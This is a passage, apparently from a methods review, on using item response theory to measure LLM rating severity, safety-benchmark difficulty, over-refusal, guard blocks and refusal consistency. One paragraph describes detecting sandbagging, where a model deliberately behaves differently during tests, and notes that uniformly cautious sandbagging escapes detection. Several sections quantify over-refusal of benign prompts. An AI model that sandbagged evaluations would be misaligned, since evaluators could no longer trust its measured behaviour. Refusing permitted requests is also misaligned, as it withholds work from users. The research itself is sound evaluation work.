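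Llama accounts for much of the range, since the other eight models lie within 0.58 of each other. It also has by far the lowest capability score. Sachdeva and Boudol found a correlation of 0.52 between severity and capability across 33 models, so the more capable models tended to be closer to the human median. They suggest several possible reasons, including changes in training over time, the spread of reasoning models and better judgment about nuance. The data can't separate these explanations. Twenty-five of the 33 models come from four companies, so they are not 33 independent cases.

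### Variation by question, order and target group

A single severity value summarizes a model well only if the model is equally severe on every survey question. To check this, Sachdeva and Boudol added a correction for each combination of question and model. Of the 90 corrections, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about nine at the loosest significance level they marked.

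All nine models were less severe on the overall hate-speech question than their general severity would predict. They were mostly more severe on dehumanization, violence and genocide, which Sachdeva and Boudol attribute to a more literal reading of those questions. A model can therefore readily call a comment hate speech but be reluctant to agree that it calls for killing. The overall question most resembles a guard's task, so the general severities probably understate how readily these models would flag comments if they had to give a single verdict.

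Question order also affects measured severity. Sachdeva and Boudol kept the same comments and questions but reversed the survey, so that it began with genocide and ended with sentiment. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four with the lowest capability scores: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. For these four, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.31 (MiniMax) to 1.84 (GPT-OSS). A factor of 1.84 reduces a probability of 50% to 35%. It corresponds to a rise in severity of 0.61, which would move GPT-OSS from −0.76 to about −0.15, slightly above GPT-5.4's severity with the original order.

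Asking one question per prompt had less effect on most models. The severities of GPT-5.4, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Kimi and GPT-OSS moved by less than 0.2, but MiniMax's fell from −0.40 to −1.03.

The last check was whether the models treat equally hateful comments differently depending on the group targeted. In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning if it behaves differently for groups with the same latent position. For example, an exam question about sailing might be harder for children from inland towns than for equally able children from the coast. Here the models play the role of items. Sachdeva and Boudol used a larger set of 5,990 comments, covering 14 target groups. Of the 126 combinations of group and model, 82 showed a significant departure from the model's general severity.

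All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most did the same for comments about Jews. The models generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than expected. The more capable models also generally flagged comments about Black people less readily than expected, while the less capable models all flagged them more readily.

These results are differences from human ratings, which may themselves be biased, so they don't necessarily show bias in the models. Sachdeva and colleagues report that over 80% of the raters were white and 85% were straight. They also cite an earlier analysis of this corpus in which people were more likely to see hate in comments about groups they belonged to. If too few Muslims took part for their views to affect the average, comments about Muslims may have harm levels that are too low, and a model that rated those comments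 correctly would seem oversensitive. The number of significant results also doesn't measure the size of the differences, since with thousands of comments even small differences can be statistically significant.

### Disordered thresholds

A survey question with five answer options has four thresholds. They should rise in order, because moving a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a worse comment than moving one from "neither" to "agree". If they don't, psychometricians call them disordered.

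Suppose that a question has three answers and that θ − δ − α is 0. If the thresholds are −0.5 and 0.5, the middle answer has a probability of 45% and the outer two have 27% each. If we swap the thresholds, the middle answer drops to 23% and the outer two rise to 38% each. With the swapped thresholds, the middle answer is never the most probable one for any comment, so it no longer marks a range of the scale, and raters go almost directly from one extreme to the other.

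Sachdeva and Boudol checked the order of the thresholds in a separate fit that used only the language models' ratings, with all the original answers available. The thresholds for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending were in order. Insult and status each had one step out of order. Dehumanization, violence and genocide had no consistent order.

The nine models nevertheless agreed with each other quite well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 for violence and 0.72 for dehumanization, though only 0.55 for genocide. High agreement doesn't show that the answers are in order, because an agreement statistic only compares the answers that different raters give to the same comment. If all nine models choose "strongly disagree" for the same comments and "strongly agree" for all the others, they agree perfectly without ever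 using the three answers in between. Finding the disorder requires comparing how each answer is distributed across comments of different harm levels.

Human raters show the opposite combination of low agreement and high reliability. Sachdeva and colleagues found alphas below 0.5 for the original answers to all ten questions, yet Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 0.94 for the comments' positions on the scale. This is possible because the model allows for disagreement between raters of different severity and adjusts for those differences when it places the comments.

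Human raters' thresholds can be disordered too. The corpus team had already merged the five answers on genocide into two because the human thresholds didn't work properly, and they did the same for status, dehumanization and violence. On the three most extreme questions, a model's "neither agree nor disagree" is poor evidence that the comment lies between its "disagree" and "agree" comments, so looking for middle answers there is an unreliable way to find undecided cases.

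### Stability across versions and tasks

A severity is more useful if it stays the same when a company updates its model or an operator uses the model for something else. Sachdeva and Boudol didn't compare fits across tasks, but Sunkavalli (2026) did so for essay marking in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve language models each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times, using the rubric of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which gives up to 1,000 points.

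On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave marks 30 points higher than the human ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave marks 189 points lower, a range of 219 points. Someone choosing a marker by its correlation with human marks would have missed this difference. A correlation doesn't change if a marker takes 100 points off every essay, and all twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five:

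| Older and newer model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |

The two Sonnet updates went in opposite directions, so an operator can't assume that a company's models are getting steadily stricter. Randomness in the output probably doesn't explain the changes, because lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 moved the average mark by no more than 9 points for any of the 11 models tested this way. But Sunkavalli reached all the models through one company's servers, and some of the changes could come from how that company runs them.

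Such changes are fairly easy to detect. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would reveal four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, and the smallest would need about 100 essays. Detecting them matters because they cause wrong decisions when a cutoff is applied. With a pass mark of 600, the essays that the original Nova Lite failed but the human reference would have passed made up 56% of the whole set. Adjusting its marks by a constant, estimated from 100 essays, reduced this to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%, so a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

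Severity also depended on the task. When Sunkavalli moved from Portuguese essays to a collection of English ones, the models' severities shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human marks. Language, topic and marking scheme all changed at once, but changing only the marking scheme had nearly as large an effect. Asking for one overall mark on the same Portuguese essays, instead of five separate marks, shifted severities by between −0.79 and +0.41. Rewording the instructions left the ranking of the models by severity mostly intact in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but much less so in English (0.56).

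There is also evidence against giving each language model a single severity. On two of the four sets of English essays, all 11 models were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Scores that follow the first pattern respond less to differences in quality, which would appear as lower discrimination in the 2PL and as misfit in the Rasch model.

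Cong and colleagues give another reason for caution, from a study of 17 small open models that rated news summaries. They identified the summaries that were hard to judge by averaging how far the ratings fell from the fitted model's predictions. Humans and language models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all about which were hard to judge (0.15). Limiting the comparison to expert humans and the larger language models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness was only 0.09. If the same is true of harmful texts, a scale based on human ratings could rank the texts well without showing which ones the language models disagree about.

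### From prompted raters to guards

None of these studies fits guard classifiers as items on a harm scale. Sachdeva and Boudol's models answered ten questions about an online comment, whereas a guard usually gives one verdict on a request to a chatbot or on the chatbot's reply. Guards also have their own training and category definitions. Given how much severity changed with the questions and the marking scheme, we shouldn't expect a model's severity as a survey rater to predict the location of a guard built on the same model.

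The study also covers only one kind of harm, and the comments are largely in English. Each model rated each comment once, mostly at a temperature of 1 where the setting was available, so the results can't distinguish a model whose rating of a comment varies between runs from one that always gives the same unexpected rating. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that repeated sampling would add little to the standard errors because they used so many comments. This is convincing for the analyses with 5,990 comments, but the severities in the table were estimated from 70.

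Their design would be easy to apply to hate-speech guards. A researcher could run each guard on the comments, keep the human harm levels fixed and fit the guard's a and b. The 70 reference comments would be too few to estimate b precisely. With a discrimination of 1, each verdict contributes at most 0.25 to the information about b, so the standard error would be at least 0.24, more than a fifth of the distance between GPT-5.4 and Llama. The larger set would reduce that minimum to 0.03 and has enough comments to estimate the discrimination too.

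## Prompts as items in safety benchmarks

Most researchers who use item response theory in AI safety want to compare chatbots rather than texts, so they treat chatbots as respondents and prompts as items. Each prompt has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each chatbot has a safety ability θ.

Two large studies from 2026 fitted the 2PL to safety benchmarks in this way. Their main aim was to shorten safety tests, but the fitted difficulties are also relevant to where refusing models change their behaviour.

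### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models on eight published benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They collected one response from each model to each prompt at temperature zero. Each benchmark's own judge scored each response as zero or one. After dropping prompts without valid scores and prompts on which every model scored the same, they had 5,067 left.

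| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Prompts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | 296 | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | fine-tuned language model | 438 | refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | refusing harmful requests | language model | 676 | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering benign requests that look harmful | language model | 1,318 | refusal strictness, reversed |
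| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | text-similarity model | 817 | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | 802 | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | search for set phrases | 520 | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | health requests where harm depends on context | search for set phrases | 200 | contextual harm |

They fitted a separate 2PL to each of the eight benchmarks. The fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a likelihood-ratio test rejected the simpler Rasch model, which assumes equal discriminations, for all eight. However, the Rasch model scored better for seven of the eight under a criterion that heavily penalizes extra parameters.

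They also tried adding a minimum pass probability, as examiners do for multiple-choice questions that candidates can guess. This improved the fit only for HarmBench, and only by one of two criteria. They suggest that a lenient judge may have passed some responses regardless of the model's ability. Adding a minimum changes the meaning of b. With a minimum of 0.2, for example, the pass probability at θ = b is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

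### Why the fit needed priors

The data here cover at most 192 models and thousands of prompts, whereas an exam board may have thousands of candidates for fifty questions. With so few models, ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting can fail to produce finite estimates. Suppose every model with θ above 0.3 refuses a harmful request and every model below 0.3 complies. A steeper curve always fits better, so the fitted discrimination grows without limit. Similarly, if nearly all models refuse a request, its fitted difficulty can fall towards minus infinity.

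Regularized fitting prevents this by adding priors, which are mild assumptions about which parameter values are plausible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior for the discriminations and a normal prior for the items' intercepts (−ab in the notation used here).

To check whether the priors helped, they split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and compared the discriminations of the 25 highest-discrimination prompts in one half with those of the same prompts in the other. These prompts kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with priors. The remaining loss is still considerable, so a prompt that seems to separate models very sharply probably does so partly because of the particular models in the study.

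### Two or three factors

Each model has eight abilities, one per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of hidden quantities that could reproduce the correlations between the abilities. Across the 134 models with a valid score on every prompt, one factor explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

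The evidence against a single safety scale is strong. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, but both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.77 to −0.67). Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. A plain average of safety scores therefore counts refusal several times, and including OR-Bench-Hard partly cancels it out. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptively chosen prompts reproduced the models' ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three pointed the same way, the correlation was 0.96.

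The evidence for exactly three factors is weaker. Some statistical criteria select two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues consider only "at least two" robust. Truthfulness and contextual harm rest on two benchmarks each. The factor names are also loose, since Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but falls under truthfulness. The two contextual-harm benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones whose judges search for set phrases, so that factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals.

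A difficulty of 1 on HarmBench cannot be compared with a difficulty of 1 on TruthfulQA, because the two scales are unrelated. Even HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which measure nearly the same thing, have separate scales, each with its own zero and unit.

### Fixed and adaptive short tests

A fixed short test keeps only prompts with high information across the pool of models. Computerized adaptive testing chooses prompts separately for each model. It starts from a guess at θ, sends the prompt with the highest information at that value, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats.

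The two invented items from the first section show how one step works. Suppose we start at θ = 0, with a standard normal prior. Item B (a = 2, b = 1) has information of 0.42 there and item A (a = 1, b = 0) has 0.25, so the test begins with B. If the model passes, the most probable θ rises to 1.00. If it fails, the estimate falls only to −0.17, because a model at 0 had an 88% chance of failing. As the estimate settles, the test tends to select prompts that have high discriminations and difficulties near the model's ability, so that some models of similar ability pass them and others fail.

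Fonseca Rivera and colleagues evaluated short tests on models that they had left out of the fitting. They first built three fixed tests of 25 prompts each, one for each factor. The table compares them with random selections of 25 prompts:

| Factor | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
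| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing the prompts helps for the first two factors and makes almost no difference for the third.

Adaptive tests can be shorter still. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated scores with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts. They also reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, using 97 to 99% fewer prompts. The advantage over random selection shrank to 4 to 21% with 25 prompts, and with 50 prompts random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

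A short test that reproduces a benchmark score has the same faults as the benchmark. It doesn't show that the score predicts how a model behaves in real use.

The fitted curves can also be used to identify unlikely patterns of responses, such as a model passing the hardest prompts but failing easy ones, even when its total score is ordinary. Examiners use person-fit statistics, which measure how unlikely a pattern is, to look for cheating and careless answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. It detected most models that changed their behaviour on only some prompts, but missed most of those that became more cautious on every prompt, because they looked like ordinary models with a higher θ. When a model's pattern is unlikely, the difficulties fitted to the whole pool are a poor guide to where its behaviour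 changes.

### Separating models near the ceiling

Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the 2PL to six benchmarks. They took results for four of them from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, and tested 29 models themselves on the other two, SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. Many of the judges gave graded verdicts, which Spagliardi and colleagues converted to 1 for the safest grade and 0 for everything else.

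"Safety" means rather different things in different benchmarks. WMDP includes multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe. A model can therefore score high on "safety ability" because it knows little biology.

One of their main findings is that models with nearly perfect safety scores can differ widely in fitted ability. On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 hostile prompts written by people, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. The fitted abilities of those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The spread was similar among 19 models that scored above 95% on HarmBench.

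Spagliardi and colleagues interpret this as better resolution among the safest models, but much of it could come from stretching the scale. Simply taking the log-odds of the raw scores turns 0.957 and 0.999 into 3.1 and 6.9. The order of the models hardly changes, since raw scores and fitted abilities had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. With 1,000 prompts, a score of 0.999 means one unsafe response, so the order at the top can depend on one or two of the judge's verdicts on any scale.

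### When random prompts do as well

Spagliardi and colleagues expected adaptive testing to help most where discriminations vary widely, because a few prompts then provide most of the information. They measured this variation as the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by the mean. The table shows how many adaptively chosen prompts it took to reproduce the full ranking of ten held-out models with a correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random prompts did.

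| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Spread of a | Adaptive prompts needed | Correlation, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |

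Adaptive testing succeeded most clearly on AIR-Bench, which covers 314 categories of risk, where six prompts replaced 5,694. The spread of the prompts' discriminations is only a rough guide to how well adaptive testing works. SimpleSafetyTests has the smallest spread, but adaptive testing still worked much better there than random selection.

On HarmBench, randomly selected prompts did slightly better than adaptively selected ones. This seems to conflict with the ten-prompt result from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but the two studies used different models and measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured the error in the predicted score, while Spagliardi and colleagues measured only the ranking.

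Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench. Random selection needed about 556 prompts to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, while adaptive testing had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Adaptive testing did better only on very short tests, with a correlation of about 0.71 against 0.46 at 19 prompts. Its poor results on longer tests may be due to the small number of models. After setting ten aside, Spagliardi and colleagues had 19 models to fit the parameters of 11,435 questions, so many of the highest discriminations were probably due to chance. Random selection also has an advantage because the full ranking uses the plain share of safe responses, which weights every prompt equally, whereas a fitted ability gives more weight to prompts with high discriminations.

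Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a method without item response theory, ranking prompts by how evenly they split the models between safe and unsafe responses, with the most even first. This matched adaptive testing on Anthropic Red Team and SimpleSafetyTests, but was worse on AIR-Bench (0.83 against 0.91 with six prompts) and WMDP (0.81 against 0.90 with 78). Counting responses may be enough for someone who only wants a list of prompts that divide a pool of models. A 2PL fit also estimates the ability level at which each prompt divides them and how sharply it does so.

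### What a prompt's difficulty can show

A prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability level around which a population of models changes its behaviour. Two models with the same ability, θ, disagree about the prompt with probability 2P(1 − P), which is highest, at one half, when θ = b.

Two models with similar abilities can still respond differently to the same prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models with abilities so similar that a 40-prompt test couldn't distinguish them on any benchmark. These pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of these disagreements may be variation between runs, which can't be measured with one response per prompt. As with the ten models in the first section, an even split between models doesn't show that any single model is undecided, and a prompt's difficulty need not match its distance from any one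 model's decision boundary.

A prompt's difficulty also depends on which models are in the pool. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters are specific to the models tested, not intrinsic to the prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need their own calibration.

Part of this dependence is only a change of units, like the shift in guards' locations when a study uses more harmful texts. If a newer pool of models is one unit safer on average and varies half as much, a prompt with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5 on the old scale has a = 0.75 and b = −1 on the new one. The prompt now looks easier and less discriminating, although each model is as likely to refuse it as before.

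Anchors can correct a change of units, but not a change in the prompts' order of difficulty. If developers train new models on HarmBench's published prompts, those prompts will become easier relative to similar unpublished requests. This would be differential item functioning between old and new models, and no single scale would describe both.

The make-up of the pool matters too. Of the 192 models, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If they all refuse a prompt because of something in their shared training, the 2PL treats this as 36 separate pieces of evidence. The pool also includes Llama Guard 4, a guard classifier rather than a chatbot.

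Even for a fixed population, estimates of b are fairly imprecise. For a prompt with a = 1 and b = 0, the standard error is at least 0.17 with 170 models and 0.41 with 29, even if we already know every model's θ and the prompt's discrimination. The ranking of prompts by difficulty is probably more reliable than their estimated discriminations. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found this for translated versions of two capability benchmarks, though not for safety prompts.

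### The inversion for over-refusal prompts

HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both give a 1 for the desired response, but this is a refusal on HarmBench and an answer on OR-Bench-Hard. If we place both sets of prompts on a single scale of refusal strictness, with stricter models at higher θ, the curve for a benign prompt falls instead of rising:

P(answer) = σ(a(b − θ))

A high b now means that only very strict models refuse the prompt, so most models handle it correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data show this inversion. When they fitted all prompts with a single dimension, the loadings, which serve as discriminations, were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

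The inversion can cause mistakes when the benchmarks are fitted jointly, because log-normal priors like those in both studies allow only positive discriminations. A benign prompt would then get a discrimination (*a*) close to zero and a nearly flat curve, and a procedure that selects informative prompts would discard it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided this by fitting the benchmarks separately and allowing negative loadings in the joint analysis.

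Another solution is to record a 1 for every refusal, whether or not refusing was right. All the curves then rise with strictness, and b is the strictness at which half of the models refuse. Prompts that look more harmful to the models have a lower b. Ideally, every harmful prompt would have a lower b than every benign one, and a model whose θ lay between the two groups would handle both kinds well. If the groups overlap, models refuse some benign prompts more readily than some harmful ones, and making a model stricter or more lenient can't fix its errors on those prompts.

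Models differ in more than strictness. Squaring the correlations of −0.67 and −0.77 gives 0.45 and 0.59, so roughly half of the variance in over-refusal isn't shared with refusal of harmful requests. Differences in the models' judgment and errors by the judges could each account for some of this unshared variance.

### The ideal-band model

Some prompts call for something between a full answer and a refusal. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a good response warns them without giving instructions for making poison gas. A model can fail by refusing or by revealing too much, so neither a rising nor a falling item response curve fits.

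Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a curve with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. It is the product of a rising and a falling curve:

P(success) = A σ(a(θ − b_l)) σ(a(b_u − θ))

The formula is designed for propensities, tendencies such as risk aversion where both too much and too little can cause failure. The constant A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. For narrow bands, the discrimination is increased from a to a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the band's width, to keep the probability at each limit close to one half. The formula becomes the ordinary 2PL when there is no upper limit, and the falling curve for over-refusal prompts when there is no lower limit.

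They didn't apply the model to refusal, but it is easy to do so by letting θ stand for refusal strictness. The table shows the probability of a good response to three invented prompts, all with a = 2:

| Strictness θ | Harmful request, b_l = −1 | Benign request, b_u = 1 | Request needing a careful answer, band −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
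| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The third prompt has two indecision regions. Models near −1 split between a careful answer and one that reveals too much, and models near 1 split between a careful answer and a refusal. The binary scores don't distinguish these two kinds of failure. A model at −2 and a model at 2 have the same chance of failing the third prompt, and only their scores on the other two prompts show which is too lenient and which is too strict.

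The width of the band matters as well as its midpoint. A request for a cake recipe and the question about cleaning products could both have a midpoint of 0, but almost any model answers the first correctly, while only a moderately strict model answers the second correctly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that replacing the two limits with their midpoint generally made predictions of models' success slightly worse.

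GPT-4.1 reads each prompt with a written scale from −3 to 3 and assigns the limits. Unlike b in the two benchmark studies, the limits therefore don't depend on the responses of a pool of models, but they do depend on the written scale and the annotator. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, none of them refusal. A newer annotator recovered both intended limits exactly for 30.5% of 8,374 synthetic test questions and came within one level of both for 83.2%. One level is a large error if we want to know exactly where a model changes its behaviour.

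The original experiments covered preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the tendency to give opinions on matters one knows nothing about. The last is the closest to refusal, since a model can be too ready or too reluctant to answer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push 12 models towards one extreme or the other, and in most cases the fitted θ followed closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. Adding information about the tendency to give uninformed opinions to a predictor of models' success improved its score by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ideal band is a sensible way to describe refusal, but nobody has yet shown that it fits refusal data better than two separate one-sided scales.

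### Refusals that the model didn't write

All these methods assume that the recorded response came from the model, but when a guard classifier blocks a request, the block can look like a model refusal in the data.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, separated classifier blocks from the model's own refusals by checking the information that each provider's interface returns with a response. On OR-Bench-Hard, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for 73.7% of the apparent over-refusal rate of 23.6%.

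The split between blocks by a guard and refusals written by the chatbot differs greatly between models. Across 7,664 prompts from ten benchmarks, Jordan counted 794 blocks and 790 written refusals for Opus 5, while none of the other five models had more than 146 blocks. Haiku 4.5, from the same company as Opus 5, had no blocks and wrote refusals to 32.8% of the prompts. Comparing the two models' total refusals therefore means comparing a chatbot and its guard with a chatbot alone.

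A fitted θ for Opus 5 would therefore describe the combined system. If the company raised the guard's threshold until it blocked none of these prompts, the over-refusal rate would fall to between 6.2% and 23.6%, depending on how many of the newly admitted prompts the model itself refused. The fitted θ could therefore change even though the model had not. Treating blocks as missing data creates a different problem, because it removes the prompts on which the guard intervened. To find where a chatbot is undecided, it is better to record blocks and written refusals separately and fit the guard and the chatbot as two respondents.

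## Repeated sampling of the same prompt

We can find out whether a single model decides consistently on a prompt by sending it the prompt several times. We don't need a pool of other models or a fitted item response model.

### Refusal probability and entropy

Let p be the probability that a given model, at given sampling settings, refuses a given prompt. If the model refuses r times out of k, the estimate of p is r/k, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k). Entropy turns p into a measure of indecision:

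H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.29 when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and 0 when the model always does the same thing. The table compares a prompt a model refuses half the time with one it refuses 95% of the time.

| Responses (k) | Standard error, p = 0.5 | Standard error, p = 0.95 | Chance that all k are refusals, p = 0.5 | Chance that all k are refusals, p = 0.95 | Average estimated entropy, p = 0.5 |
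|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 50% | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 3% | 77% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.04 | under 0.001% | 28% | 0.97 |

With one response, the estimate of p is always 0 or 1 and the estimated entropy is 0, whatever the true values are. A single refusal is also weak evidence, because both kinds of prompt often produce one. If the two kinds are equally common, one refusal leaves a 34% chance that the model refuses the prompt only half the time. Ten refusals out of ten reduce that chance to about 0.2%.

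Finer distinctions take many more runs. With 25 runs, the standard error for a rate near 50% is about 10 percentage points, so 50% and 60% are hard to tell apart. Halving that error takes 100 runs. Estimated entropy is also too low on average when there are few runs, so entropies from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent 90 prompts to four models up to 100 times each. The estimated failure rates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Broadwater warns that the standard error formula assumes independent runs, so the true error is larger if something on the server affects several responses at once.

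*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, adds up the probabilities that a model assigns to a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", instead of sampling responses. This requires access to the token probabilities and misses refusals with other wording. It can also count ordinary answers as refusals, since the list includes "No,".

### How often verdicts change

The flip rate, the share of prompts that draw more than one verdict, depends heavily on the number of runs. Larsen's rates of 18 to 28% for four small models came from 20 runs per prompt. A model that refuses a prompt 95% of the time and otherwise complies has a 23% chance of doing both in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. A prompt that flips may therefore have a refusal rate far from 50%. With five seeds at each temperature, the average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

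Larsen also checked how well a few responses reproduce the majority verdict of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority for 92.5% of prompts, three did so for 95.1% and ten for 97.8%. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the responses being checked are among the 20. They also don't help find undecided prompts, since 11 refusals out of 20 give the same majority verdict as 20 out of 20.

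Much of the variation was between refusing and answering in part. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Counting it as full compliance lowered the rate to 17.8%. Consistency also varied widely by topic. For the 112 requests about copyrighted material, the most common verdict accounted for an average of only 57% of the 20 responses, compared with 99% for the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen assigned topics by keyword, so these groupings are approximate.

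There is less evidence about the largest models. Jordan collected four new responses for each of 4,518 cases in which one of six production models had refused a benign or controversial prompt. In 399 cases (9%), the new responses included both refusals and non-refusals. GPT-5.6 sol accounted for 9 of these mixed cases and Haiku 4.5 for 144. Four runs are too few to detect variation reliably, since they would show none for 81% of prompts with a refusal probability of 95%. Prompts that a model refuses only occasionally would also rarely have entered the sample.

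### Noise from servers and judges

Some of this variation is unrelated to the request. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses across five seeds for 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists three likely causes on commercial servers: rounding errors depend on how many requests a server processes together, some models route tokens to different sub-networks depending on other users' requests, and companies spread requests over different hardware.

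Judges also add noise. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response all five times, yet Larsen's judge gave mixed verdicts on nine of them. Setting the judge's temperature to zero reduces this noise, though sometimes only modestly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which judges changed their verdict on identical input from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A researcher can measure this noise by having the judge label the same response several times.

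It also helps to count refusals rather than harmful answers. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), agreement between two judges on which responses were refusals was about 0.95 for both models compared (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement on which responses were unsafe was only 0.47 for one model and 0.21 for the other. For the first model, the judges seem to have differed mainly in their thresholds, since the second judge flagged as unsafe 147 of the 152 responses the first flagged, and 266 more.

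### Ten runs in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) combined repeated runs with item response theory in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 commercial models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. They ran most of the models at four settings of temperature and related sampling options, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration responded ten times to every prompt in every language, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and the top two grades counted as safe.

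They extended the 2PL so that both safety ability and difficulty can change with the language. For prompt i, configuration j and language L,

P(safe) = σ(a_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (b_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a_i | the prompt's discrimination, the same in every language |
| θ_j | the configuration's safety ability in English |
| δ_jL | the change in that configuration's ability in language L |
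| b_i | the prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ_L | extra difficulty shared by all prompts in language L |
| τ_iL | extra difficulty of this particular prompt in language L |

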